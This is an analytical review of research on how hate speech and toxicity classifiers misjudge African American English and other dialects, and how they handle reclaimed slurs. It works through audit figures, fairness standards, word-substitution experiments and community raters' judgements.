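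The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. At a prevalence of 0.29%, 10,000 tweets would include 29 hateful ones, and about 14 or 15 of them would be among the 320 highest-scoring tweets. This would greatly help a moderator with limited time, but if a website deleted all 320, about 95% of the deleted tweets would not be hateful. Many of the highest-scoring non-hateful tweets were offensive without attacking a group, and others quoted or mentioned hate.

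These results make false alarms the more likely explanation for much of the gap in the tweet audits. One classifier labelled 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate. If its error rates were the same for both groups, the prevalence of hate would have to differ by at least 3 percentage points, because each extra point of prevalence raises the flag rate by at most one point. At least 3% of Black-aligned tweets would then be hateful, about 16 times Tonneau and colleagues' figure for English.

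One weakness of this argument is that Black-aligned users wrote only about 2% of the tweets in the archive the audits used, so a high rate among them would barely affect the average for all English tweets. The studies also used different definitions of hate and tweets from different years. Reading a random sample of the flagged tweets would be much better evidence.

### The dispute over equal prevalence

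Most audits lack evidence on how toxicity compares between dialects, so they rely on an untested assumption. Sap and colleagues assume that both dialects are equally toxic, and say that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms about swearing and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues instead expect more racism in white-aligned tweets, because African Americans are often the targets of racism.

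Sap and colleagues assume that toxicity as a whole is equally prevalent across dialects. That is a reasonable starting point, but two dialects could contain the same amount of toxic speech and different amounts of identity hate. Davidson and colleagues' reasoning is more specific, but it applies better to anti-Black racism than to the whole identity hate label, which also covers hostility towards women, gay people, religious groups and others. They see no reason to expect a difference in sexism.

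Existing labels do not settle the dispute, because the dialect with the higher share of hate labels differs between collections. In Davidson's 2017 tweets, it is white-aligned English. In a larger set of 123,886 texts, *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports hate labels on 8% of AAE texts and 7% of Standard American English texts. These shares depend on how researchers chose the texts, and raters who misread AAE could also distort them.

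In the invented example, group A has the higher false positive rate under either assumption about prevalence, but the size of the gap changes. If prevalence is 0.5% in both groups, group A's false positive rate is ten times group B's. If prevalence is 0.3% in group A and 0.6% in group B, as Davidson and colleagues' expectation would suggest, the same flag rates imply that it is about 16 times group B's. For the two false positive rates to be equal, hate would have to be about six times as prevalent in group A as in group B. An auditor who can't measure prevalence can at least report how much it would have to differ between the groups to explain the gap in flag rates.

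Researchers could feasibly measure how common hateful texts are in each dialect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.25%, they would need to read about 9,400 random texts per dialect. This is far fewer than the 540,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues had people label. Their US sample can't support the comparison, however, because if 2% of its 30,000 tweets were Black-aligned, it would contain only about 600 such tweets, of which perhaps one would be hateful.

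### Rival standards of fairness

People who agree on all these numbers may still disagree about whether a classifier is fair. One standard, equal flag rates, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group's texts. Another, equal false positive rates, applies that requirement only to harmless texts.

Davidson and colleagues test for racial bias with the null hypothesis that a tweet's chance of being assigned to an abusive class doesn't depend on its author's racial group. But they also expect more racism in white-aligned tweets. If they are right, a perfectly accurate classifier would fail the test, because it would flag those tweets more often. A higher rate of hate labels for Black-aligned tweets would also be stronger evidence of error than if racism were equally common in both groups.

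Sap and colleagues compare false positive rates and call a difference between groups a violation of "equality of opportunity", where the opportunity is a harmless tweet's chance of staying online.

If hate is more prevalent in one group's texts than in the other's, a classifier that works equally well for both groups can't meet the equal flag rate standard. Suppose 1% of group A's texts and 0.5% of group B's are hateful, and the classifier has a catch rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.2% for both groups. It flags 0.90% of group A's texts and 0.55% of group B's. To equalise the flag rates, a website could wrongly flag more of group B's harmless texts, raising that group's false positive rate to 0.55%. Or it could cut the catch rate for group A to 35%, which would leave up more hateful texts, whose targets may well also belong to group A.

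Equal false positive rates are a better standard than equal flag rates for judging whether a classifier mislabels a dialect as hate. They are harder to check, because someone has to decide which texts are harmless, and members of the community may disagree with hired raters. Flag rates can be compared without that judgement, and a difference between them is a useful warning sign. A large difference also matters to the people whose posts are removed, whatever its cause.

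A classifier with a low false positive rate can also miss much of the hate it should catch. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested a list of offensive keywords on sentences in eleven languages. In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the implicit hate. In Arabic, it flagged only 4% of the harmless sentences but missed all of the implicit hate. An auditor who compared only false positive rates would conclude that the list treated Arabic speakers far better than English speakers.

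## Comparisons that hold words or meaning constant

AAE tweets and white-aligned tweets differ in grammar, spelling, vocabulary and subject matter, and any of these could raise an identity hate score. Some researchers have narrowed down the cause by comparing texts that share a word, a topic or a meaning. Their results suggest that particular words, above all the n-word, affect the hate label more than grammar does. But in the only audit where the n-word's share can be calculated, it seems to explain less than half of the gap between dialects.

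### Tweets that share a word

In the second experiment of their 2019 audit, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. They used the same tweets and classifiers as before, but drew random samples of 100 tweets from each group.

The test covered two words. The n-word with an -a ending appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The n-word with an -er ending was too rare to test, appearing in 61 black-aligned tweets and 555 white-aligned ones.

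The table gives the share of these tweets that each classifier put in its hate or racism class.

| Word in the tweet | Class and training data | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | Hate, Davidson's tweets | 57.8% | 64.5% | 0.90 |
| n-word | Hateful, Founta's tweets | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.98 |
| n-word | Racism, Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.96 |
| n-word | Racism, a later Waseem collection | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.03 |
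| b-word | Hate, Davidson's tweets | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.15 |
| b-word | Hateful, Founta's tweets | 7.4% | 2.7% | 2.73 |
| b-word | Racism, Waseem and Hovy's tweets | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| b-word | Racism, a later Waseem collection | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.96 |

The figures near 1% are probably too high. For tweets with the b-word, the classifier trained on Davidson's data has a hate rate of 1.7% and an offensive rate of 98.8%, which add up to more than 100% even though each tweet gets only one label. This would happen if the averages left out samples in which no tweet got the label. The lowest possible figure would then be one tweet in 100, so the racism rows provide very little information.

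The n-word rows are more informative. Among tweets with this word, the gap in hate labels between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets disappears or slightly reverses. Davidson and colleagues had expected a reversal, because they thought the word was more likely to be hostile in white-aligned tweets. They take the result as a sign that separating hate from offensive language works to some extent. But the classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled more than half of the black-aligned tweets with this word as hate and nearly all the rest as offensive, although that dataset's definition of hate speech excludes everyday use of the word.

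The result is different for the b-word with Founta's data. Among tweets containing it, black-aligned ones got the hateful label 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. The cause could be other words in the tweets rather than grammar, because the comparison holds only one word constant. For example, the difference would arise if about 5% of the black-aligned tweets with the b-word also contained the n-word and none of the white-aligned ones did.

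Among tweets with the n-word, both Waseem classifiers also labeled black-aligned tweets sexist about 1.5 times as often as white-aligned ones. That word has no obvious connection to sexism, so other words in the tweets probably cause the gap.

### How much of the gap one word can explain

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much the n-word contributed to the gap in the first experiment, since both experiments drew on the same tweets. For the classifier trained on Davidson's data, black-aligned tweets with the word add 2.25% × 57.8%, or 1.3 percentage points, to that group's hate rate. White-aligned tweets with the word add 0.1 points to theirs. The difference is 1.2 points, about 40% of the 3.0-point gap. The same calculation for Founta's data gives 1.9 of 5.0 points, or 38%.

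Without those tweets, the ratio of hate rates would fall from 2.57 to about 2.0 for Davidson's data and from 1.81 to about 1.6 for Founta's. So a word found in one in 44 black-aligned tweets accounts for about two-fifths of the gap, and other tweets account for the rest. Davidson and colleagues suspect that more innocuous features of AAE also contribute, but they did not examine which features their classifiers relied on. A real difference in how much hate the tweets contain could contribute too.

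The n-word might matter even more for toxic-bert, whose average identity hate scores in Ghimire's audit differed by 0.041 between AAE and white-aligned tweets. If toxic-bert gave every tweet containing the word a score of 1, and the word were as common in Ghimire's tweets as in Davidson and colleagues', it would add 0.0225 to the AAE average and 0.0015 to the white-aligned average. That would explain 0.021 of the gap, or about half.

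This illustrates how to test the explanation, but it can't show how much the word contributed. Ghimire selected individual tweets, not users, so that sample probably contains the word more often, but toxic-bert is unlikely to score every such tweet 1. Removing the tweets with the word from both of Ghimire's sets and recalculating the averages would show how much it contributed.

### Replacing words and sorting by grammar

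A more direct test is to change the words in a tweet and score it again. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, did this with two BERT classifiers, one trained on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's. They applied both to 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 0.9. In about 6,000 tweets that contained swear words, they replaced each one with a milder word, such as "man" for the n-word, "people" for the b-word and "butt" for "ass".

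They also searched the 50,000 tweets for words and phrases typical of AAE grammar. The table gives only the hate classes.

| Tweets | Hate, Davidson's data | Hateful, Founta's data |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 AAE tweets | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| With swear words, original | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Same tweets, swear words replaced | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| With auxiliary verbs such as "finna" or "we was" (4,169) | 1.0% | 5.6% |
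| With markers such as "he be" or "I been" (1,211) | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| With markers such as "ain't" or "he done" (1,893) | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| With constructions such as "don't never" (138) | 2.2% | 2.2% |

When the swear words were replaced, the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled four-fifths fewer tweets as hateful. It labelled the edited tweets as hateful about as often as AAE tweets in general. The n-word probably accounts for most of the drop in hateful labels, since Davidson and colleagues' classifier, trained on the same data, labelled over 90% of tweets containing that word as hateful, but at most 7% of those containing the b-word.

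For Davidson's data, the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, and the classifier labelled almost entirely different tweets as hate. It gave the label to about 148 tweets before the edits and 116 after, and 109 of those 116 had not been labelled hate before. One tweet, a complaint about relationship problems, went from offensive to hate when "people" and "man" replaced the b-word and the n-word. The classifier's hate label evidently depends heavily on wording, and removing the slurs does not make it reliable.

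In a manual check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept the same meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to repeat the experiment without the original code or word list. They also found fewer hate, offensive and abusive labels after replacing swear words, but the results depended heavily on the choice of replacements, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

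Grammar made little difference in the three larger categories. Tweets containing forms like "finna" or "he be" were labeled hate about as often as AAE tweets in general, at least 85% of which contain none of the listed forms. If the forms raised hate scores by themselves, tweets containing them should have been labeled hate more often. Some of the listed phrases include the n-word or b-word, which should have raised the rates, so those phrases are unlikely to have masked an increase caused by grammar. The last category's 2.2% is only three of 138 tweets.

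Harris and colleagues did not compare these tweets with standard English versions of the same sentences, so other features of the tweets could have masked a small effect. A word list also can't detect a missing "is". Ghimire's interactive tool includes sentence pairs that differ only in a missing "is" or a double negative, but the paper reports no identity hate scores for them.

### Spelling, topic and meaning

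*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) covers tweets, YouTube videos and spoken interviews. The researchers scored general toxicity, not identity hate, using Perspective and two Detoxify classifiers. They also tested three tools that measure whether a text sounds positive or negative.

They begin with three pairs of sentences:

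| Sentence | Perspective | Detoxify | Detoxify Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't forget you | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Cant fuhgit you | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| All my friends on the porch and never in the house | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All my n***as on the porch and neva ina house | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| You're white | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| You're black | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Changing a sentence to "Cant fuhgit you" raises Detoxify's toxicity score from 0.03 to 0.76, enough to be flagged at a threshold of 0.7, although the sentence contains no slur and mentions no group. Spelling can evidently change the score a lot, at least for general toxicity, but "fuhgit" also looks a bit like a disguised swear word, and the new version drops "I" and the apostrophe. The porch sentences change both a word and several spellings, so they don't show which change mattered. The last pair is about naming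 a group, and Detoxify gives even "You're white" a score of 0.88.

To go beyond hand-picked sentences, Resende and colleagues counted expressions from a dictionary of Black American speech with more than 1,800 entries. Among the 500 tweets they tested, the top fifth of those with at least one such expression scored above roughly 0.55 on Perspective, while the top fifth of those without any scored above 0.25. Removing texts with swear words did not significantly change their results.

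This seems to conflict with Harris and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Harris and colleagues examined hate labels on tweets chosen because they contained swear words, while Resende and colleagues examined toxicity scores across all their texts. Many things besides swearing can affect a toxicity score.

Resende and colleagues then used regression to separate the effect of AAE expressions from those of swearing, sexual language, negation and parts of speech. They scaled each count so that the lowest in the dataset was 0 and the highest was 1. On tweets, AAE expressions had a coefficient of 0.22 for Perspective, compared with 0.86 for swear words. For Detoxify, the figures were 0.18 and 0.95. AAE expressions had a significant effect on Detoxify Unbiased's scores for the videos and interviews, but not for tweets.

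Each video shows one person reviewing a film from a list of the best ever made, so differences in toxicity scores are less likely to come from arguments or depressing subjects. AAE expressions still predicted higher Perspective scores.

The dictionary is a weak measure of dialect, though. African American reviewers and other reviewers both used about 1.03 of its expressions per sentence. In the interviews, the white speakers from Ohio used slightly more per sentence than the African American speakers. Many entries are presumably also ordinary words in other kinds of English. The regressions therefore show that texts with more of these expressions score higher, but not necessarily that texts in AAE do.

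To control for meaning, Resende and colleagues paired texts from the top and bottom 2.5% of scores, then used a language model to find pairs that were similar in meaning. Only 568 of about 586,000 YouTube pairs qualified. The text with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 48% of these pairs and fewer in 37%. Among the 243 interview pairs that qualified, it had more in 77% and fewer in 12%. They found no such pairs of tweets.

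These results combine toxicity classifiers with tools that measure positive or negative tone. The similarity cut-off was fairly loose, at 0.5 on a scale where 1 means the model's vectors for the two sentences point in the same direction. Two sentences about the same film could count as a match even if one praised it and the other insulted the director. A longer sentence also has more room for both AAE expressions and offensive words. The matching is therefore weaker evidence than scoring two versions of the same sentence.

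### Other dialects and the typo control

Words also cause errors in other varieties of English, and classifiers can score toxicity too high or too low. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) studied Perspective's general toxicity score using 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines.

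They first found words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets. They then put these words into 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike *person*", to see how each word changed the score. This separates words that raise the score from words that merely appear in tweets that score high for other reasons.

Names of groups often raised Perspective's scores. "You are a Tamilian!" (a person from southern India) scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Abusive local words often had little effect. A sentence with a Hindi swear word scored 0.10, and the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. A website using Perspective in India might therefore flag a mention of Tamil people but miss an insult that most local readers would recognise.

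Ghosh and colleagues also asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. Indian raters found the group that included "muslim" and "hindu" no more offensive than words that barely affected Perspective's scores. Nigerian raters found their corresponding group, which included "feminist" and "maggot", more offensive than words with little effect, so an outsider can't safely assume which words a classifier has misjudged.

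This method tests words from different countries, not the grammar of Indian or Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues' audit of image-generator filters comes closer to testing whole dialects because it compares the same prompts in several varieties. It also addresses the objection that a filter may react to any unfamiliar spelling rather than to dialect in particular.

To test this, they added random typos to each standard English prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured distance with a language model that represents each text as a list of numbers. They repeated the procedure five times. The table gives changes from standard English in percentage points for two of the filters.

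| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T: dialect | Typos | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI: dialect | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | +16.8 | 0.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.8 |

The typos made almost no difference for NSFW-T, so unfamiliar spelling in general does not explain its false alarms on AAE and Chicano English. For OpenAI's moderation model, typos reproduced more than a third of the drop on AAE and about 60% of the drop on Jamaican English. Part of that model's drop on these dialects therefore seems to come from a general difficulty with unusual text.

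Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters wrongly associate features of marginalised dialects with toxicity. That fits the results for AAE and Chicano English, but NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English less often than the standard versions. NSFW-T probably reacts to particular features found in only some of these dialect versions.

The typo control also can't separate the effects of grammar and vocabulary. One harmless prompt about a skateboarder scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE. But the AAE version also changed "dynamic jump trick" to "a sick jump trick and stuff", so the word "sick" may have mattered more than the grammar. Typos can also make alarming words harder for the classifier to recognize. In one violent prompt, typos lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.13, while the AAE version scored 0.84.

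In a smaller test, OpenAI's model flagged 27.7% of harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The drop from standard German to Bavarian was larger, from 31.9% to 24.1%. Dialect did not significantly change how often the model flagged harmless prompts in either language. As in the main audit, these figures cover other categories besides hate.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) tests language models as judges of toxic statements in many language varieties. The judges' instructions cover the target group and the speaker's intent as well as the severity of the language, so the task is closer to detecting identity hate than general toxicity scoring is. The test measures agreement with human raters separately from consistency across dialects. Both matter because a judge could be consistent while wrongly flagging the same harmless greeting in every dialect.

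### Whether machine-written dialect is a fair test

Researchers use machine-written dialect because it is hard to find natural texts that say the same thing in two dialects. Rios's *FuzzE* used generated AAE to test offensive-language classifiers, and its fairness estimates correlated only moderately with estimates from real AAE.

Dunlap and McCoy show that machine-written AAE can differ greatly from AAE written by people. They asked three language models to write tweets in AAE and compared these with tweets by people. Llama 3 used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people did, but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o mini used "ain't" half as often as people did and habitual "be" twice as often. A filter that reacts to "ain't" would look worse on Llama's tweets than on tweets by people.

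For the hate label, the most important difference between the real and machine-written tweets is vocabulary. In the real tweets, the n-word was among the ten most common subjects of both "ain't" and habitual "be", but none of the models used it as the subject of either. Dunlap and McCoy suggest that training models to avoid harmful language may also suppress parts of AAE. If the n-word causes much of the identity hate gap on real tweets, a test with machine-written tweets could miss much of that gap.

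Machine-written AAE can also add content unrelated to dialect. When Dunlap and McCoy asked for life stories, the models often wrote about poverty, gangs and absent fathers. The models' texts, especially GPT-4o mini's, were also more positive overall than what people said and wrote. Either tendency could change a classifier's score.

Kim and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, rewrite existing prompts in dialect. A second model then translated the dialect versions back into standard English, and toxicity and meaning changed very little on automatic measures. This suggests that the main content survived, but it doesn't show that the dialect was natural or that nothing was added. One AAE version described a boy as "tired as hell" where the original had "exhausted", and translating it back could easily remove the added swear word.

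Kim and colleagues also kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 rewrote in all five dialects. If it refused the most hateful ones, the remaining prompts would be a poor test of how well the filters catch serious identity hate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no native speakers checked the prompts, and they don't claim that the text represents any community.

Machine-written pairs are still useful for a narrow question, such as whether dropping "is" raises a score, because the rest of the sentence can stay the same. They are a poor way to estimate how often a website would flag real AAE speakers, because that also depends on what people write about and which words they choose. That estimate requires real posts, with AAE speakers writing or checking the standard English versions.

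## Reclaimed slurs: classifiers compared with community members

The n-word accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in hate labels in the one audit where the calculation is possible. A classifier that could tell friendly uses of the word from hostile ones might therefore close a good part of the gap. Researchers have tested classifiers for this ability with specially written sentences and with texts rated by members of the groups that the slurs target. Classifiers do badly on most of these tests, but the raters disagree so much that the right answer is often unclear.

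### Written test cases

*HateCheck* (2020), by Röttger and colleagues, tests hate speech classifiers on short sentences. One of its 29 categories contains reclaimed slurs, and every sentence in it is labelled "not hateful". Other categories use the same words in hostile sentences. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the pair "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a classifier that judges by the word "queer" alone must get one of them wrong.

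*Checking HateCheck* (2022), a later study of the same sentences, counts 81 with reclaimed slurs and 144 in which a slur expresses hate. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, trained on Davidson's and Founta's tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The four classified about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed cases correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

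The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the slurs.

| Reclaimed slur | Sentences | BERT, Davidson's tweets | BERT, Founta's tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word with an -a ending | 19 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| f-word, two forms | 32 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| b-word | 15 | 100% | 93% | 73% | 100% |

The other 15 sentences use "queer". SiftNinja and the model trained on Davidson's tweets got all of them wrong, while the other two classifiers did better.

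A single classifier's results can range from 0% to 100% depending on the slur, which suggests that each classifier has learned how to label particular words and has no general ability to recognise reclaimed use. All four classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so swearing itself does not explain the errors.

The model trained on Davidson's tweets did well on the n-word, probably because that collection's definition of hate speech exempts everyday use of the -a form. Raters usually called such tweets offensive, though, so the model may have labeled these sentences offensive too. There are only 19 of these sentences, and a classifier that generally gets 15% of such sentences right would still get all 19 wrong about one time in 20. The classifiers that scored zero may therefore still get a small share of such sentences right.

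Perspective seems to do better on a newer test collection, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), which keeps most of HateCheck's categories but uses sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) compared Perspective's toxicity and identity attack scores on this collection. Reclaimed slurs were among the categories where the two scores differed most, with high toxicity and low identity attack. Across the whole collection, the identity attack score was more accurate than the toxicity score for all seven target groups.

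The test sentences are a more likely explanation for the conflict with HateCheck than the choice of score, since HateCheck also used Perspective's identity attack score. One of GPT-HateCheck's examples of a reclaimed slur, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur. GPT-HateCheck screened the sentences in this category by using a second model to check whether "This text is about myself" or "This text is about us" followed from each one, and a proud statement without a slur easily passes that check.

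Some of the other sentences do contain slurs, such as one that sends love to "all the incredible b*****s in my life". But Perspective may have given low scores mostly because the sentences were cheerful statements about oneself, so the scores are weak evidence that it could identify a reclaimed use of the n-word.

Jin and colleagues also found more false alarms on texts about Black people. When Perspective's identity attack score flagged one of these texts, it was right 84% of the time, compared with at least 90% for each of the other six groups. For the larger of two Llama Guard 3 models, the figures were 88% and at least 99%. About two-thirds of the texts in this collection are hateful, so flags would be right much less often on a real website, where hateful texts are rarer.

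### Judgements from inside the communities

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues chose 100 texts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Instead of using written sentences with fixed answers, they asked members of the three communities what they would want a moderation system to do.

Only about half of the 300 texts are ordinary posts. Chance and Chang report that 146 came from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a collection that annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. Eleven came from Jigsaw's comments, and a language model wrote the other two. The researchers also picked texts with either very high or very low identity attack scores from Detoxify. The results therefore don't measure how often a classifier misjudges everyday posts.

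Twenty-one people completed the task: six for the n-word, six for the f-word and nine for the b-word. The researchers recruited them through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people who work on AI, and gave them no training. These raters presumably know far more about content moderation than most members of their communities.

For each text, raters said whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and how the author was using it. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the slur and once assuming the author did not.

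The researchers compared the raters' answers with Perspective's identity attack score. For each text, they took the absolute difference between the score and the share of raters who would report the text, then averaged these differences. The shares in the table come from the study's counts of answers.

| Slur | Would report, author in the group | Would report, author outside it | Perspective's average gap, author in the group | Perspective's average gap, author outside it |
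|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective gave all 100 n-word texts an identity attack score of at least 0.40. A website that removed texts scoring 0.7 or higher would leave the lowest-scoring ones up, but a website that sent texts scoring 0.4 or higher to a moderator would send all of them.

The researchers conclude that Perspective scores texts containing the n-word as if outsiders wrote them. The gap of 0.42 supports part of this conclusion, that its scores are much too high if the author is Black. The gap of 0.14 is weaker evidence of agreement with the raters than it seems. If six raters answered independently, each with a 54% chance of saying yes, a program that gave every text a score of 0.54 would have an average gap of about 0.17. Perspective could therefore have come close to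 the raters' answers without distinguishing one n-word text from another.

The classifier's largest errors included texts that it scored far higher than the raters did. "N***a be drunk just like me and my n***as" scored at least 0.74, although few or none of the raters would report it if a Black author wrote it. A text about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the British slang word for cigarettes, scored at least 0.70. Another was a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname.

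Perspective also scored some texts too low. It gave only about 0.10 to a text that told someone to shut up and called them the f-word, though all six raters would report that text if an outsider had written it. For the f-word, the average gap was about the same whoever the author was, and the scores correlated most weakly with raters' answers. Lowering all the scores would not fix that, because some are already too low.

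### Whether a correct label exists

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually consider 0.80 high. None of the values in this study exceeds 0.33.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur derogatory here? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Is it reclaimed, if the author is in the group? | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
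| Report it, if the author is in the group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it, if the author is outside the group? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The raters agreed least about the n-word. Even when they imagined an outsider writing it, their answers about reporting matched no more often than expected by chance. With so few raters, these agreement values are rough, but values this low would be very unlikely if agreement were strong.

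Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Raters saw short texts without the conversation around them, and two of them read a tweet about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one thought it referred to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Some of the b-word texts were about actual dogs. Raters also found it hard to distinguish the questionnaire's two kinds of reclamation, pride in one's group and closeness among its members. Better instructions and the surrounding conversation would probably settle many of these cases.

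Raters might still disagree even if they knew exactly who had said what to whom. The researchers interviewed seven of them. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans. One of the two interviewees who had rated the n-word said that the -er ending signals malice more strongly than the -a ending, and that a Black speaker can use the word to look down on another Black person, for instance over class.

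The researchers argue that this kind of disagreement is informative and that developers should not treat it as error. That seems right for questions about what a community wants, but some labels are still mistakes, such as one that treats a slang word for a cigarette as a reference to a gay man.

When raters disagree, the rule for combining their answers can determine how inaccurate a classifier looks. Suppose each of six raters independently has a 24% chance of wanting to report an n-word text by a Black author. A classifier that flagged every such text would have a precision of about 3% if a flag counted as correct only when at least four raters wanted to report the text, but 81% if one rater was enough. Real raters agree slightly more than independent raters would, so the true figures would be closer together, but probably still far apart.

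Developers can instead train the classifier on the share of raters who object to a text, as the fractional labels in Civil Comments allow. A website could then choose what share justifies removal. But with six raters per text, the estimated share can easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, and getting within 0.1 most of the time would take about 100. This approach also doesn't settle which raters' objections should count when the speaker and the person offended belong to the same group.

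### Language models on the same texts

Chance and Chang used the same 300 texts to test eight systems of the kinds that are replacing Perspective. They asked whether each slur was reclaimed or derogatory and took the raters' majority view as the correct answer. Four systems were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a chatbot trained on the WildChat conversations), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They compared all eight with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7.

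They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and they did best on the b-word. On the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models.

For the n-word, however, these scores are a poor measure of the models. The raters' agreement on whether the word was reclaimed was −0.03, so the majority view may be close to arbitrary for many of the texts. Another six community members might well score near zero against it too. The b-word is a fairer test because the raters agreed somewhat more about it, but they still often disagreed with the majority, so a model can't be expected to match it either.

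WildGuard flagged every reclaimed text as harmful and nearly every derogatory one, so it barely distinguished between them. That is a failure regardless of who is right about individual texts. Llama Guard 3 had nearly the same problem with two of the slurs, the n-word and the f-word. It flagged reclaimed uses of both at high rates, and the category it assigned was nearly always hate, for reclaimed and derogatory texts alike. Chance and Chang read that category's definition as allowing in-group use, which would mean the model's output violated its own policy.

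OpenAI's moderation model gave many texts with reclaimed slurs higher hate and harassment scores than the raters' views justified, and it gave many derogatory texts with the b-word hate scores near zero. Perspective made both kinds of error on the f-word.

#### How the comparison was set up

Several of these systems don't classify text as derogatory or not, so Chance and Chang had to convert their output. They counted a text as "derogatory" if WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, although the texts were not requests and WildGuard's output doesn't specify the kind of harm. They also counted any text that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, or that ShieldGemma gave more than a 50% probability of breaking its policy.

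This can cause a reasonable flag to be counted as an error. For example, a Black author might greet friends with the n-word and then threaten somebody in the same post. A moderation system should flag the threat even though the slur is reclaimed. The human labels are also converted. Raters could say that a slur showed pride, closeness or neither, and Chance and Chang treat "neither" as derogatory, but a text that uses the word to mean cigarettes shows neither and isn't derogatory.

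The paper also reports written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model. The model normally returns only flags and scores, so its scores better reflect what a website using it would get than the explanations do.

Chance and Chang acknowledge that most of these systems were built for other jobs, and that the study's results do not show that the systems fail at those jobs. The models also date from about 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. The study is useful to a website that still runs one of these eight, but newer models need to be tested separately.

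#### Adding definitions to the prompt

To help models recognize reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang wrote a second prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". It improved results for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's model, but worsened them for Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model.

The second prompt also told the models to assume, as the raters had, that the author belonged to the community. The first prompt didn't mention this assumption, so some of the improvement may come from adding it rather than from the definitions.

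Including the definitions in the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their judgements. With the definitions, the models repeated the prompt's wording whichever label they chose. Without the definitions, they were more likely to point to something in the text, such as a laughing emoji. A language model can easily quote a definition, so the quotes don't show that the models applied the definitions.

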